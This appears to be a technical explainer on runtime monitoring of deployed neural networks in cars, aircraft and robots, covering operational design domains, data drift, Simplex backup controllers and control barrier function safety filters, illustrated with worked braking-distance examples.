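# Runtime Monitoring of Deployed Neural Networks for Drift Outside Safe Operating Bounds

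## What does it mean for a deployed network to leave its safe operating bounds?

A deployed neural network's safe operating bounds are the inputs, physical states or error levels for which its developers have established its safety. While the network is in use, a runtime monitor checks whether the network, or the machine it steers, is still within these bounds, and raises an alarm or intervenes if either starts to leave them. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes monitors that run in parallel with a network without altering it, so an engineer can add one to a system that nobody intends to retrain.

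### A fixed function in changing conditions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so the deployed network is a fixed rule *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*). Some networks retain information from one input to the next, and a few keep learning in use, but Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that most AI systems so far have been static learned mappings. If the performance of such a network declines over time, then, hardware faults aside, the cause is a change in the inputs it receives or in the correct outputs for those inputs, since the function itself is fixed.

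A deployed network can serve as a predictor or a controller. A predictor passes its output to a person or another program. For example, a hospital's network might use a patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A controller acts on a physical system, called the plant, such as a car or an aircraft. Its output changes the plant's state, and the new state determines the next input. An error can therefore put the plant in situations that were rare or absent in training, where the network is more likely to make further errors.

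Before deployment, developers test the network on examples it did not see in training to estimate its average error on similar inputs. A test set without fog gives no estimate for fog, and Ullrich and colleagues warn that performance falls rapidly once conditions depart from those of the experiment. Developers also cannot test every possible input. Even a ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels can take about 10<sup>30</sup> forms, and a car's camera produces far larger images in colour. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, conclude that validating the whole range of intended conditions is impossible for such data. They add that a network learns from examples instead of following a specification, so no document records where its competence ends. They also note that networks are often highly confident when they are wrong,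 so engineers cannot use the raw confidence score as a warning signal.

### Three kinds of bound

Suppose a neural network operates a car's brakes based on camera images. The car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and on a dry road it can brake at 5 m/s². A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops, which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. Fog would degrade the camera images, so the network might recognise the obstacle late or not at all. On a wet road, the same brake command would slow the car less.

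Engineers can bound this system by writing down the conditions in which it is meant to work, a description they call the operational design domain. SAE International, the engineers' association behind the levels of driving automation, wrote the standard definition. As reproduced in the British standards body BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), it covers the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of environment, geography and time of day. Regulators now rely on the concept. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules require manufacturers to describe the domain by its geography, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic, and to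 monitor their vehicles in service, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

An operational design domain states the conditions in which a system is intended to operate, but showing that the system is safe in those conditions takes separate evidence. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines the domain more strictly, as only the conditions in which using the learned component does not endanger the system. A monitor may also lack the data to check every condition in the domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their domain required clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, for instance no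 more than 4 degrees to either side of the runway's axis. Their data contained positions and angles but no record of the weather, so their monitor could check only the cone.

A bound can also be a set of physical states. For the car, the state consists of its speed *v* and its distance *d* to the obstacle. The safe set contains the pairs (*v*, *d*) for which the car can still stop in time, which are those with *v*²/10 ≤ *d*. At 20 m/s, the car needs at least 40 metres. Ferreira and colleagues give the same kind of rule for an industrial robot, which compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. Such a rule does not depend on weather or images, but the monitor needs an accurate distance, which it may not have if the car relies on its camera network to measure it.

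The remaining possibility is a ceiling on risk. Risk here has a technical sense, the expected value of a chosen loss:

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

*X* is a random input, *Y* is the correct output for it, and ℓ measures how bad a wrong answer is. If ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, *R* is the error rate. A developer might show that a network errs on 2% of cases and declare it fit for use as long as the rate stays below 3%. This bound applies only to a population of cases, because a single prediction is either right or wrong and has no error rate.

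A system can cross any of these bounds without crossing the others. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to their landing images without changing the recorded aircraft positions. Every foggy image was outside the domain, which was limited to clear weather, but the physical state was the same as before. The share of images with errors rose from 20.2% to 24.2% in light fog and 29.3% in dense fog. Under an illustrative ceiling of 25%, which would be far too lax for a real landing, the network in light fog would be outside its domain but within its risk bound.

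Suppose a crate falls from a lorry 30 metres in front of the car, on a dry road in sunshine, and the domain description covers debris. The network recognises the crate and brakes at once, but the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it has left the safe set even though the conditions match the description and the network's error rate is unaffected. Or suppose the camera mountings across a fleet slowly work loose, and the networks misjudge distances more often than the ceiling allows. If the cars habitually brake early, each of them still stops in time, on roads and in weather that the description covers. Only the risk bound has been broken, but the developers have lost the evidence for their claim of safety.

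The network's training data set another boundary, which may differ from all of these. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the inputs the network was trained on. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may hold too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign that appears often in training. Training data can also extend beyond the intended operating conditions. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of a public set of 12,212 runway images fell inside their own landing cone. Many inputs outside the cone would therefore resemble the training data of a network trained on the full set. An unfamiliar input is thus a fallible sign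 of danger, since a network may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones.

### How the data change

A single odd image may be an accident. Distribution shift, or drift, is a change in the probability distribution of the data that a deployed model receives, and it may come suddenly or over years. The usual classification starts from a way of splitting the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs:

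*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*) · *P*(*X*)

In a covariate shift, *P*(*X*) changes and *P*(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. Some inputs become more frequent and others less, but each input still has the same correct answer. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a vision model trained by day and deployed at night, and a vehicle that meets more fog than its designers anticipated. Such a shift can raise a network's error rate because the network has only approximated the relation between inputs and answers, and has done so best where it had many examples. Suppose it errs on 2% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. With fog in 5% of images, its error rate is 2.9%. With fog in 30%, the rate is 7.4%, although neither the network nor the correct answers have changed.

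A shift in the inputs can also improve a network's predictions. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring with statistical tests, uses sepsis prediction as an example. If a hospital's patients become somewhat younger, no alarm is needed, because younger patients are well represented in the training data and their sepsis risk is easier to predict. If the patients become much older than those in the training data, the predictions get worse. A shift counts as harmful when it raises the network's risk by more than a stated tolerance, so a monitor that reacts to every change in the inputs will report many harmless shifts.

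Concept shift is a change in *P*(*Y* | *X*), the relation between input and correct output. In the sepsis example of Prinster and colleagues, a new microbial strain appears that is especially severe in children, so a child's record that used to indicate low risk now indicates high risk. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which the price of a city-centre apartment could drop sharply with COVID-19 even though the apartment had stayed the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because *P*(*Y* | *X*) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate. A monitor that looks only at inputs cannot detect it. If the inputs arrive with the same frequencies as before, the monitor needs the correct answers, which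 in a hospital may arrive days later or never.

For controllers, Hodge and colleagues report a parallel distinction between shifts that alter what the system observes, such as nightfall, and shifts that alter how its surroundings respond, such as a change in tyre friction. In the car example, fog is a shift of the first kind because it changes the images but not the obstacle's position or how the brakes work. The wet road is a shift of the second kind. If the water is barely visible in the image, the network receives a familiar input and gives its usual command, but the car responds differently.

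### False alarms, missed alarms and delay

A monitor can fail by raising an alarm when the system is within its bounds (a false alarm) or by failing to raise one when the system is outside them (a missed alarm). For drift, the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a shift and the alarm, also matters because an alarm that comes after the damage has the same practical effect as no alarm.

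The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating a case of this sort. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras and includes a component that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the component either failed to detect conditions such as glare and airborne dust or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that an updated version might have affected three of the nine crashes. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), the regulator asked for the delay between an obscuring condition coming into view and the system recognising it, the delay between recognition and the driver's alert, and a list of the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all.

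Designers cannot simply reduce all these errors together. Most monitors compute a score of how suspicious the situation looks and raise an alarm above a threshold. Because safe and unsafe situations produce overlapping scores, a lower threshold catches more of the unsafe ones but also interrupts more of the safe ones. More evidence makes the two easier to tell apart, but it takes time to collect. Suppose a network's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Among 50 predictions, the expected number of errors rises from one to two, a difference that often arises by chance. Among 1,000 predictions, it rises from 20 to 40, and an alarm set at 30 errors would rarely miss the increase or go off without one. However, the network may make hundreds of predictions at the higher error rate before the alarm goes off.

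In the runway experiment, catching more errors meant rejecting many more images that the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position, the look of the image and the network's internal values. Together, the monitors rejected just under half of the images on which the network erred, but they also rejected correctly handled images amounting to 31% of the whole test set. The check of internal values alone caught a fifth of the errors and wrongly rejected 6.6% of the set. Dario and colleagues judge the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use. How disruptive a false alarm is depends on the response to it, which might be a message to an engineer, a repeated measurement or a handover to a simpler backup controller.

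### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

Claims about monitored systems come in two logical forms. One is the worst-case guarantee, which holds for every state in a set, without exceptions or probabilities. For the car, it might be that full braking from any state with *v*²/10 ≤ *d* stops the car before it hits the obstacle. This guarantee depends on a model of the plant, in this case the assumption that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² whenever the controller commands it. It does not cover whether the network will command full braking.

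A statistical guarantee holds on average or with a stated probability. One that Prinster and colleagues describe applies to prediction sets, which are ranges of answers that a method attaches to a network's output. Each set contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method needs no model of the physical system being controlled and no access to the network's interior. But the probability is an average over all cases. If nine images in ten are clear and one is foggy, coverage of 95% in clear air and 45% in fog still averages 90%, even though the sets miss the correct answer for more than half of the foggy images. Another guarantee in the same paper limits the probability that a monitor will ever raise a false alarm, for instance to 1%, however long it runs. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy that bound, so the bound has to be read together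 with evidence on missed alarms and delay.

Statistical guarantees depend on an assumption about the data instead of a plant model. Most require that the data in use come from the same distribution as the calibration data, or meet a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, under which the order of the observations carries no information. Drift breaks this condition, so a prediction set designed to contain the true value 90% of the time may no longer do so. A drift monitor can test for the same condition, treating data that would be very improbable under exchangeability as evidence of a shift.

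## How can a simple backup controller take over from a learned one?

Engineers can obtain a worst-case safety guarantee for a machine controlled by a neural network without proving anything about the network. In the Simplex architecture, they add a second, simpler controller as a backup and prove that it can keep the machine safe after taking over in any of a known set of states. A runtime monitor switches control to the backup before the network can take the machine out of that set.

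Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the backup-controller design in the 1990s for upgrading the software of a running plant. Factories and armed forces were keeping outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production or cause an accident. Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote did not help. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, called this the upgrade paradox: a new version on a minority of the computers is outvoted and has no effect, but if it is on the majority, a bug in it brings the system down. They demonstrated their alternative on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked without making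 the pendulum's control worse. A neural network can take the place of the untested upgrade in this design.

### Why only two of the three components need proof

The advanced controller, here the network, controls the machine most of the time. The backup controller may be slower or clumsier, but it is simple enough to verify. The decision module, which is the runtime monitor, reads the machine's state at fixed intervals and selects which controller's command reaches the motors or brakes.

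Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a fast, unverifiable sorting routine and a slow, verified one. Checking that a list is in order takes a single pass, so a small verified program can check the fast routine's output and call the slow one if the output is wrong or late. This program must also prevent the fast routine from adding, deleting or altering items. The final list is then always correct, however the fast routine works.

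Often nobody can tell whether a command to a machine is the right one, so Sha proposes checking only the state it would put the machine in. A poor command does no lasting harm if the backup can still stabilise the machine afterwards. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose newer software should stay within the limits of a backup based on the control software of the older 747.

The safety proof covers the backup controller and the decision module. The backup must keep the machine safe starting from any state in some region, and the decision module must switch to the backup before the machine leaves that region. The engineers need to know only one thing about the network, which is the range of commands it can issue.

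### When the decision module has to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which currently satisfy all safety constraints, from recoverable ones. The recoverable states form a forward invariant set under the backup controller, meaning that once the system is in the set, the backup keeps it there forever. An admissible state may not be recoverable because machines have inertia. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 metres from an obstacle, is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the collision.

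Take the car from the previous section, and let the backup be a program that brakes at the full 5 m/s². The recoverable region is then the safe set already described, *v*²/10 ≤ *d*, whose edge at 20 m/s lies at a gap *d* of 40 metres. The decision module cannot wait for that edge, however, because it reads the state only once per period, and the network may accelerate in the meantime. It should let the network continue only if the car would still be recoverable after one more period of the worst command the network is permitted to give. With a period *T*, a largest acceleration *a* and a braking rate *b*, the condition is

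*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms are the distance covered during the period, and the last is the braking distance from the speed reached at its end. If the period is 0.1 s and the worst command is +3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s covers about 2.0 metres in one period and reaches 20.3 m/s. It then needs 41.2 metres to stop, so the backup must take over once the gap falls below about 43.2 metres.

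The safety proof works by induction. If the condition holds at one reading, the car will still be recoverable at the next, whatever the network does in between. If the condition fails at that next reading, the backup takes over from a recoverable state and stops the car in time.

The margin of 3.2 metres depends on how often the module reads the state. If it read the state only every half second, it would have to switch at 56.6 metres. A module that sees each command before it reaches the car can base its calculation on that command instead of the worst possible one. If the network proposes to hold the car's speed for the next 0.1 s, 42 metres are enough, and if it is already braking fully, 40 metres are enough.

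If a wet road reduced the braking to 4 m/s², a car that switched at the last permitted moment could hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

For most plants, the recoverable region has no simple formula. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex system around a small neural network that balanced a real pendulum. They approximated the region by a four-dimensional ellipsoid (two angles and two angular speeds) and computed an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. When a hard push sent the pendulum towards instability under the network, the index reached the limit and the backup restored balance. Their module used only the current state, though they acknowledge that a general guarantee would require looking a step ahead. They relied instead on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true region.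 To test this, they sampled the ellipsoid's surface while varying the model's parameters by 5% and found no state from which the backup failed, although sampling cannot rule out such a state.

For their other machine, a wheeled rover in a corridor, they defined zones around obstacles instead of deriving a region from equations. The speed limit drops with each zone closer to an obstacle, and the innermost zone triggers a stop. The monitor and the backup measure distance with a laser scanner, not the camera, so the safety check does not depend on a learned vision system. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle.

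### Handing control back

A backup that keeps control after its first intervention leaves the machine slow or clumsy for the rest of its task. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, addressed this with a programming framework for robots that specifies the return to the advanced controller as well. The designer defines a smaller, "safer" region inside the safe one and has to establish three properties:

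- Under the backup, the system never leaves the safe region.
- From any safe state, the backup brings the system into the safer region within a finite time and keeps it there for at least one decision period.
- From the safer region, no sequence of commands can take the system out of the safe region within two periods.

The module switches to the backup when some sequence of commands could take the system out of the safe region within two periods, and returns control to the learned controller when the system is in the safer region. Looking two periods ahead ensures that the backup runs at least once before the system can leave the safe region. For the car, looking 0.2 s ahead instead of 0.1 s would move the switching point from 43.2 to about 46.5 metres.

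Desai and colleagues tested the SOTER framework on a surveillance drone flying a course between four points. With the unprotected controller, the drone took 10 seconds on average but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 with SOTER switching between the two. SOTER also used the backup to land the drone when the battery ran low, which it defined as the point where the remaining charge, minus the most any command could use in two periods, was no longer enough to land from the greatest height flown.

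In 104 hours of simulated flight, the backups took control 109 times to avert a possible failure, and the advanced controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the operating system had not run the backup soon enough. The proof assumes that each component runs on schedule, which an ordinary operating system does not ensure. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the same weakness. The guarantee requires the backup and the decision module to run in every control cycle, so it no longer holds if an operating-system fault crashes either one. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which enforces deadlines, would have prevented their crashes. Nesti and colleagues went further and used a hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated virtual machines,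 to separate the network from the safety functions.

### Checking plans instead of verifying the backup

For complicated plants, a verified backup may be infeasible. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not require one. The backup is an unverified planner, which may be another neural network, and the decision module checks each of the backup's plans during operation.

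At every step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the planner extends it into a sequence of commands that should end in a safe state. The decision module simulates the sequence on a model of the plant. If disturbances can affect the plant, the module computes all the states the plant might reach. It accepts the sequence only if the system stays admissible throughout and would remain so if the last command continued indefinitely. The module stores an accepted sequence and executes its first command, which is the one the advanced controller proposed. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command of the last sequence it accepted.

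Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 42.5 metres, and the network proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². Accelerating for 0.1 s and then braking to a standstill would take 43.2 metres, so the module rejects the proposal and applies its stored braking plan. If the network instead proposed to hold the speed, the car would need 42 metres to stop, and the module would accept.

Mehmood and colleagues proved that a system which starts with a safe plan stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, as long as the module never accepts an unsafe plan. A module that rejected every plan would also meet this condition, so they also proved that the advanced controller is always in charge if all its commands are recoverable and neither the planner nor the module misses a safe plan.

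Researchers tested the design in simulation. In one test, twelve robots crossed to opposite sides of a circle. The decision module rejected ten proposals, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a harder test, F-16 aircraft flew towards each other across a circle, following plans from neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier researchers had mostly analysed that system with two aircraft at a time. With three, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a required minimum of 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with a smallest separation of 1,500.5 feet.

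A half-foot margin is a good result if the model is exact, because it means the module intervened no more than it had to. On real aircraft, a small error in the model would use up that margin. The module can allow for such errors by computing sets of possible states, which took about two milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear dynamics. Mehmood and colleagues consider that computation currently intractable for large nonlinear systems such as the fifteen aircraft.

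### Early switching, chattering and missing fallbacks

A common complaint about Simplex is that it takes control away too early. Engineers can rarely compute the recoverable region exactly, so they use a smaller region that they can prove is recoverable, and the backup intervenes in many harmless states. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Damare and Roy, 2022) derives the switching condition automatically from a barrier certificate, a function that proves the backup safe. It reports that the conditions were not overly conservative for a small power grid under a neural controller. A safety filter avoids full takeovers by altering the network's command only as far as safety requires.

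Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarged the region by using what the system knows about its situation. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. A region that is valid for every bend is small, so they computed in advance a separate one for each range of curvature and had the robot combine only those that applied to the stretch ahead. They also gave it two backups, a slow one with a large region and a fast one with a smaller region. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average. In simulation, a faulty controller could stray 0.44 metres on average before a backup took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each backup alone.

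On the real robot, some of that gain was lost to a larger safety margin. In simulations that matched the model, looking one control step (0.05 s) ahead kept every run within the limit. On the hardware, where the wheels and motors did not behave quite as modelled, the same rule let the robot stray by as much as 11 metres. Only a look-ahead of 15 steps kept it within 1 metre in all configurations, and a longer look-ahead makes the backup controller take over earlier.

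Chattering, the rapid alternation between controllers, is a danger once the module can hand control back. Suppose the car's backup starts braking at 20 m/s with a gap of 43.1 metres. After 0.2 s the car is travelling at 19 m/s with 39.2 metres left. The switching condition now requires only 39.16 metres, so a module that used it in both directions would return control to the network. If the network released the brake, the backup would have to step in again 0.1 s later. This alternation would jolt the passengers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that it can also destabilise a system even when each controller is stable by itself, and uses a dwell time, a minimum period that the backup must stay in charge. Nesti and colleagues instead made the return condition much stricter than the takeover condition, so their backup took over when the pendulum's index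 reached 1 and gave up control only when the index had fallen below 0.1. Both remedies reduce chattering by keeping the backup in charge for longer. SOTER's designers face the same choice, because a larger "safer" region gives the advanced controller more time but makes frequent switching more likely.

Finally, a backup controller needs a safe state to put the vehicle in. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. For a group of such aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-intersecting circles until a human intervenes. Nesti and colleagues' rover also depends on a person, who has to acknowledge an emergency stop before the network is allowed to drive again.

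In some states no fallback works. In the previous section's example, full braking only slows the car to 10 m/s before it hits the fallen crate. The proof is still valid, because it covers only events in the designers' model. The designers could include this event by assuming that a crate may land 30 metres ahead at any moment, but the switching rule would then limit the car to about 16.5 m/s even on an empty road.

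## How does a barrier certificate keep a system inside a safe set?

A Simplex monitor leaves the network in full control until the last permitted moment, then hands control to the backup. Engineers can instead correct the network's commands gradually, starting earlier. This requires a measure of the remaining safety margin and a limit on how fast the system may use it up. The measure is a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that satisfies mathematical conditions proving the system stays out of unsafe states. A control barrier function is a barrier certificate that also determines which control actions are permitted.

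### The three conditions

The theory covers plants whose state *x* changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *u* is the control action. The term *f*(*x*), which now describes the plant rather than the network, is how the state changes without any action, and *g*(*x*) sets how strongly the action affects each part of the state. For the car, *u* is the acceleration, so the gap *d* changes at the rate −*v* and the speed *v* changes at the rate *u*.

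A barrier function *h* assigns a number to every state, and the states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 make up the safe set. It has to meet three conditions:

- In every unsafe state, *h*(*x*) is negative.
- In every state where the system may start, *h*(*x*) is zero or positive.
- In every state of the safe set, at least one available action *u* satisfies d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*, where *α* is a positive constant.

The third condition lets the margin shrink, but more slowly the less of it remains. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this linear limit, while Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, allow any strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero. The rate of change itself follows from the chain rule:

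d*h*/d*t* = ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*)

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast *h* changes with each state variable.

Suppose the controller always chooses an action that meets the third condition. The proof of safety then takes three steps:

1. The quantity e<sup>*αt*</sup>*h* changes at the rate e<sup>*αt*</sup>(d*h*/d*t* + *αh*), which is never negative, so the quantity never decreases.
2. It therefore never falls below its starting value *h*(0), which means that *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e<sup>−*αt*</sup>.
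3. Since *h*(0) is not negative, *h*(*t*) never becomes negative, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

The safe set is thus forward invariant, like the recoverable region in Simplex. To rule out an escape at the edge, where *h* = 0, the theorem in Ames and colleagues also requires that the gradient of *h* not vanish there and that the controller's commands be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change of state causes only a proportionately small change of command.

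For the car, let *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, the distance that would remain between the car and the obstacle after full braking at 5 m/s². A car that reaches the obstacle while still moving has *d* = 0 and a negative *h*, so the first condition holds. The second holds if the car starts with at least its braking distance in front of it. For the third, the chain rule gives d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − (*v*/5)*u*. Under full braking, *u* = −5, so d*h*/d*t* = 0 and the condition holds everywhere in the safe set.

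Earlier researchers required that *h* never fall, which Ames and colleagues call stronger than necessary. The car's *h* stays constant or rises only if *u* ≤ −5, so under the earlier rule the car would have to brake fully even for an obstacle a kilometre away. The newer rule does not require this. If at least one controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, then *h* meets the third condition.

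Barrier functions resemble Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove stability. A Lyapunov function is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum. So the system must settle at the target. A barrier function proves only that the system stays within a region, whether or not it ever reaches a target.

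### The filter as a small optimisation problem

The safety filter from the previous section sits between the network and the plant and uses the third condition to determine how far to alter each command. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) extends these filters to systems whose state can jump, such as a pendulum that hits a wall.

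At any instant the filter has a measurement of the state, so everything in the third condition except *u* is a known number. The condition is therefore a linear inequality, which divides the possible actions into a permitted and a forbidden side. The filter looks for the permitted action nearest to the network's proposal *u*<sub>net</sub>:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>net</sub>‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

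This problem is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. Limits on the motors or brakes are usually additional linear constraints.

With one barrier and no other limits, the filter does not even need a solver. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give the answer as a formula. It first computes

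*η* = ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*<sub>net</sub>) + *αh*(*x*)

If *η* is zero or positive, the proposal is safe and the filter leaves it unchanged. If *η* is negative, the filter moves the proposal to the nearest point on the edge of the permitted side, where *η* is zero.

For the car with *α* = 1 per second, the condition reads −*v* − (*v*/5)*u* ≥ −*h*. Solving for *u* gives

*u* ≤ 5(*h*/*v* − 1)

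At 20 m/s, the limit tightens as the gap closes:

| Gap | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 m | +3 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

At a gap of 50 metres, the filter changes the command to −2.5 m/s² if the network proposes holding the car's speed (0 m/s²), but does not change a proposal of −4 m/s². If the network never proposes braking, the car stays at the limit, where the margin decays exponentially. Starting from the 60-metre gap, the margin falls from 20 metres to 7.4 after one second and 1.0 after three, but it does not reach zero.

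This filter starts to restrain an accelerating network at 72 metres, whereas the Simplex module did nothing until 43.2 metres and then braked fully. The constant *α* sets the trade-off between early restraint and late, hard braking. With *α* = 10 per second, the filter would permit +3 m/s² until the gap was 43.2 metres, almost exactly the Simplex switching point, and would then have to switch from acceleration to full braking within about three metres.

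A large constant also makes the filter less tolerant of slow electronics, because the proof assumes that the filter updates continuously. If the filter held the command of +3 m/s² for a tenth of a second at 43.2 metres, the car would end up about 2 centimetres short of its braking distance.

Ames and colleagues report an experiment in which a small wheeled robot stayed in its lane and kept its distance from a robot ahead. They used the barrier *h* = *D* − *τv* to maintain the distance, where *D* is the distance to the robot ahead and *τ* is the minimum time gap, which drivers estimate with the two-second rule.

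### Limits on the control action

Finding *h* is much harder than solving the quadratic program. In *ORN-CBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025) say the major challenge in the field is designing a barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited states and inputs.

The gap itself, *h* = *d*, would not work as the barrier function for the car, because its rate of change, −*v*, does not contain *u*, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. At 20 m/s and a gap of 10 metres, the condition would require −20 ≥ −10, which is false whatever the command.

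Engineers can get around this by differentiating *h* until *u* appears and limiting the higher derivatives too. Ames and colleagues call the result an exponential control barrier function, and describe a simulated walking robot that used one to place its feet on stepping stones. For the car, the method has two rate constants, one for each derivative. If both are 1 per second, the rule is *u* ≤ *d* − 2*v*, which would be sound if the car could brake without limit. At 20 m/s, however, the rule allows the car to hold its speed at a gap of 40 metres and then requires −10 m/s² at 30 metres, which is twice what the brakes can deliver.

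It is safer to start from an emergency manoeuvre that the plant can perform. The designer sets *h*(*x*) to the lowest value that some measure of safety would reach if the manoeuvre began in state *x*. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and the measure is the gap. The gap is smallest when the car has stopped, at *d* − *v*²/10, which is the barrier function used above. Ames and colleagues state that, under mild conditions, such an *h* is a valid control barrier function and the emergency manoeuvre is always among the permitted actions. The manoeuvre corresponds to the backup controller in Simplex, but the filter usually applies only part of it.

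Few plants have such a simple formula. Without one, the filter must require all of the infinitely many points on the manoeuvre's future path to be safe. In *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026) work out when such a filter still keeps the set invariant and when its commands vary continuously.

An emergency manoeuvre may also give a smaller safe set than the plant could achieve, because another manoeuvre might work better. For instance, a car that can also swerve might not need its full braking distance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, avoids this loss by working backwards from the failure states to find every state from which no sequence of commands can avoid failure. All other states form the largest possible safe set.

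The computation is generally too slow to run on a moving robot, so Derajić and colleagues trained a network to approximate its result from a map of nearby obstacles. The network's output cannot be negative, and their system subtracts it from the distance to the nearest obstacle. The predicted safe set therefore cannot overlap an obstacle on the map, even when the network makes errors. However, the robot may not be able to stay inside that set if the approximation is poor. The method had higher success rates than earlier methods on a ground robot and a quadcopter.

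### Letting a neural network serve as the certificate

*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) explains why researchers turned to neural networks for this task. Designing a certificate by hand takes considerable intuition and luck. Sum-of-squares programming automates the design, but it works only for plants with polynomial equations and scales poorly with the number of state variables. A neural certificate is a network trained to act as *h*. It is separate from the network that controls the plant, although some methods train both together.

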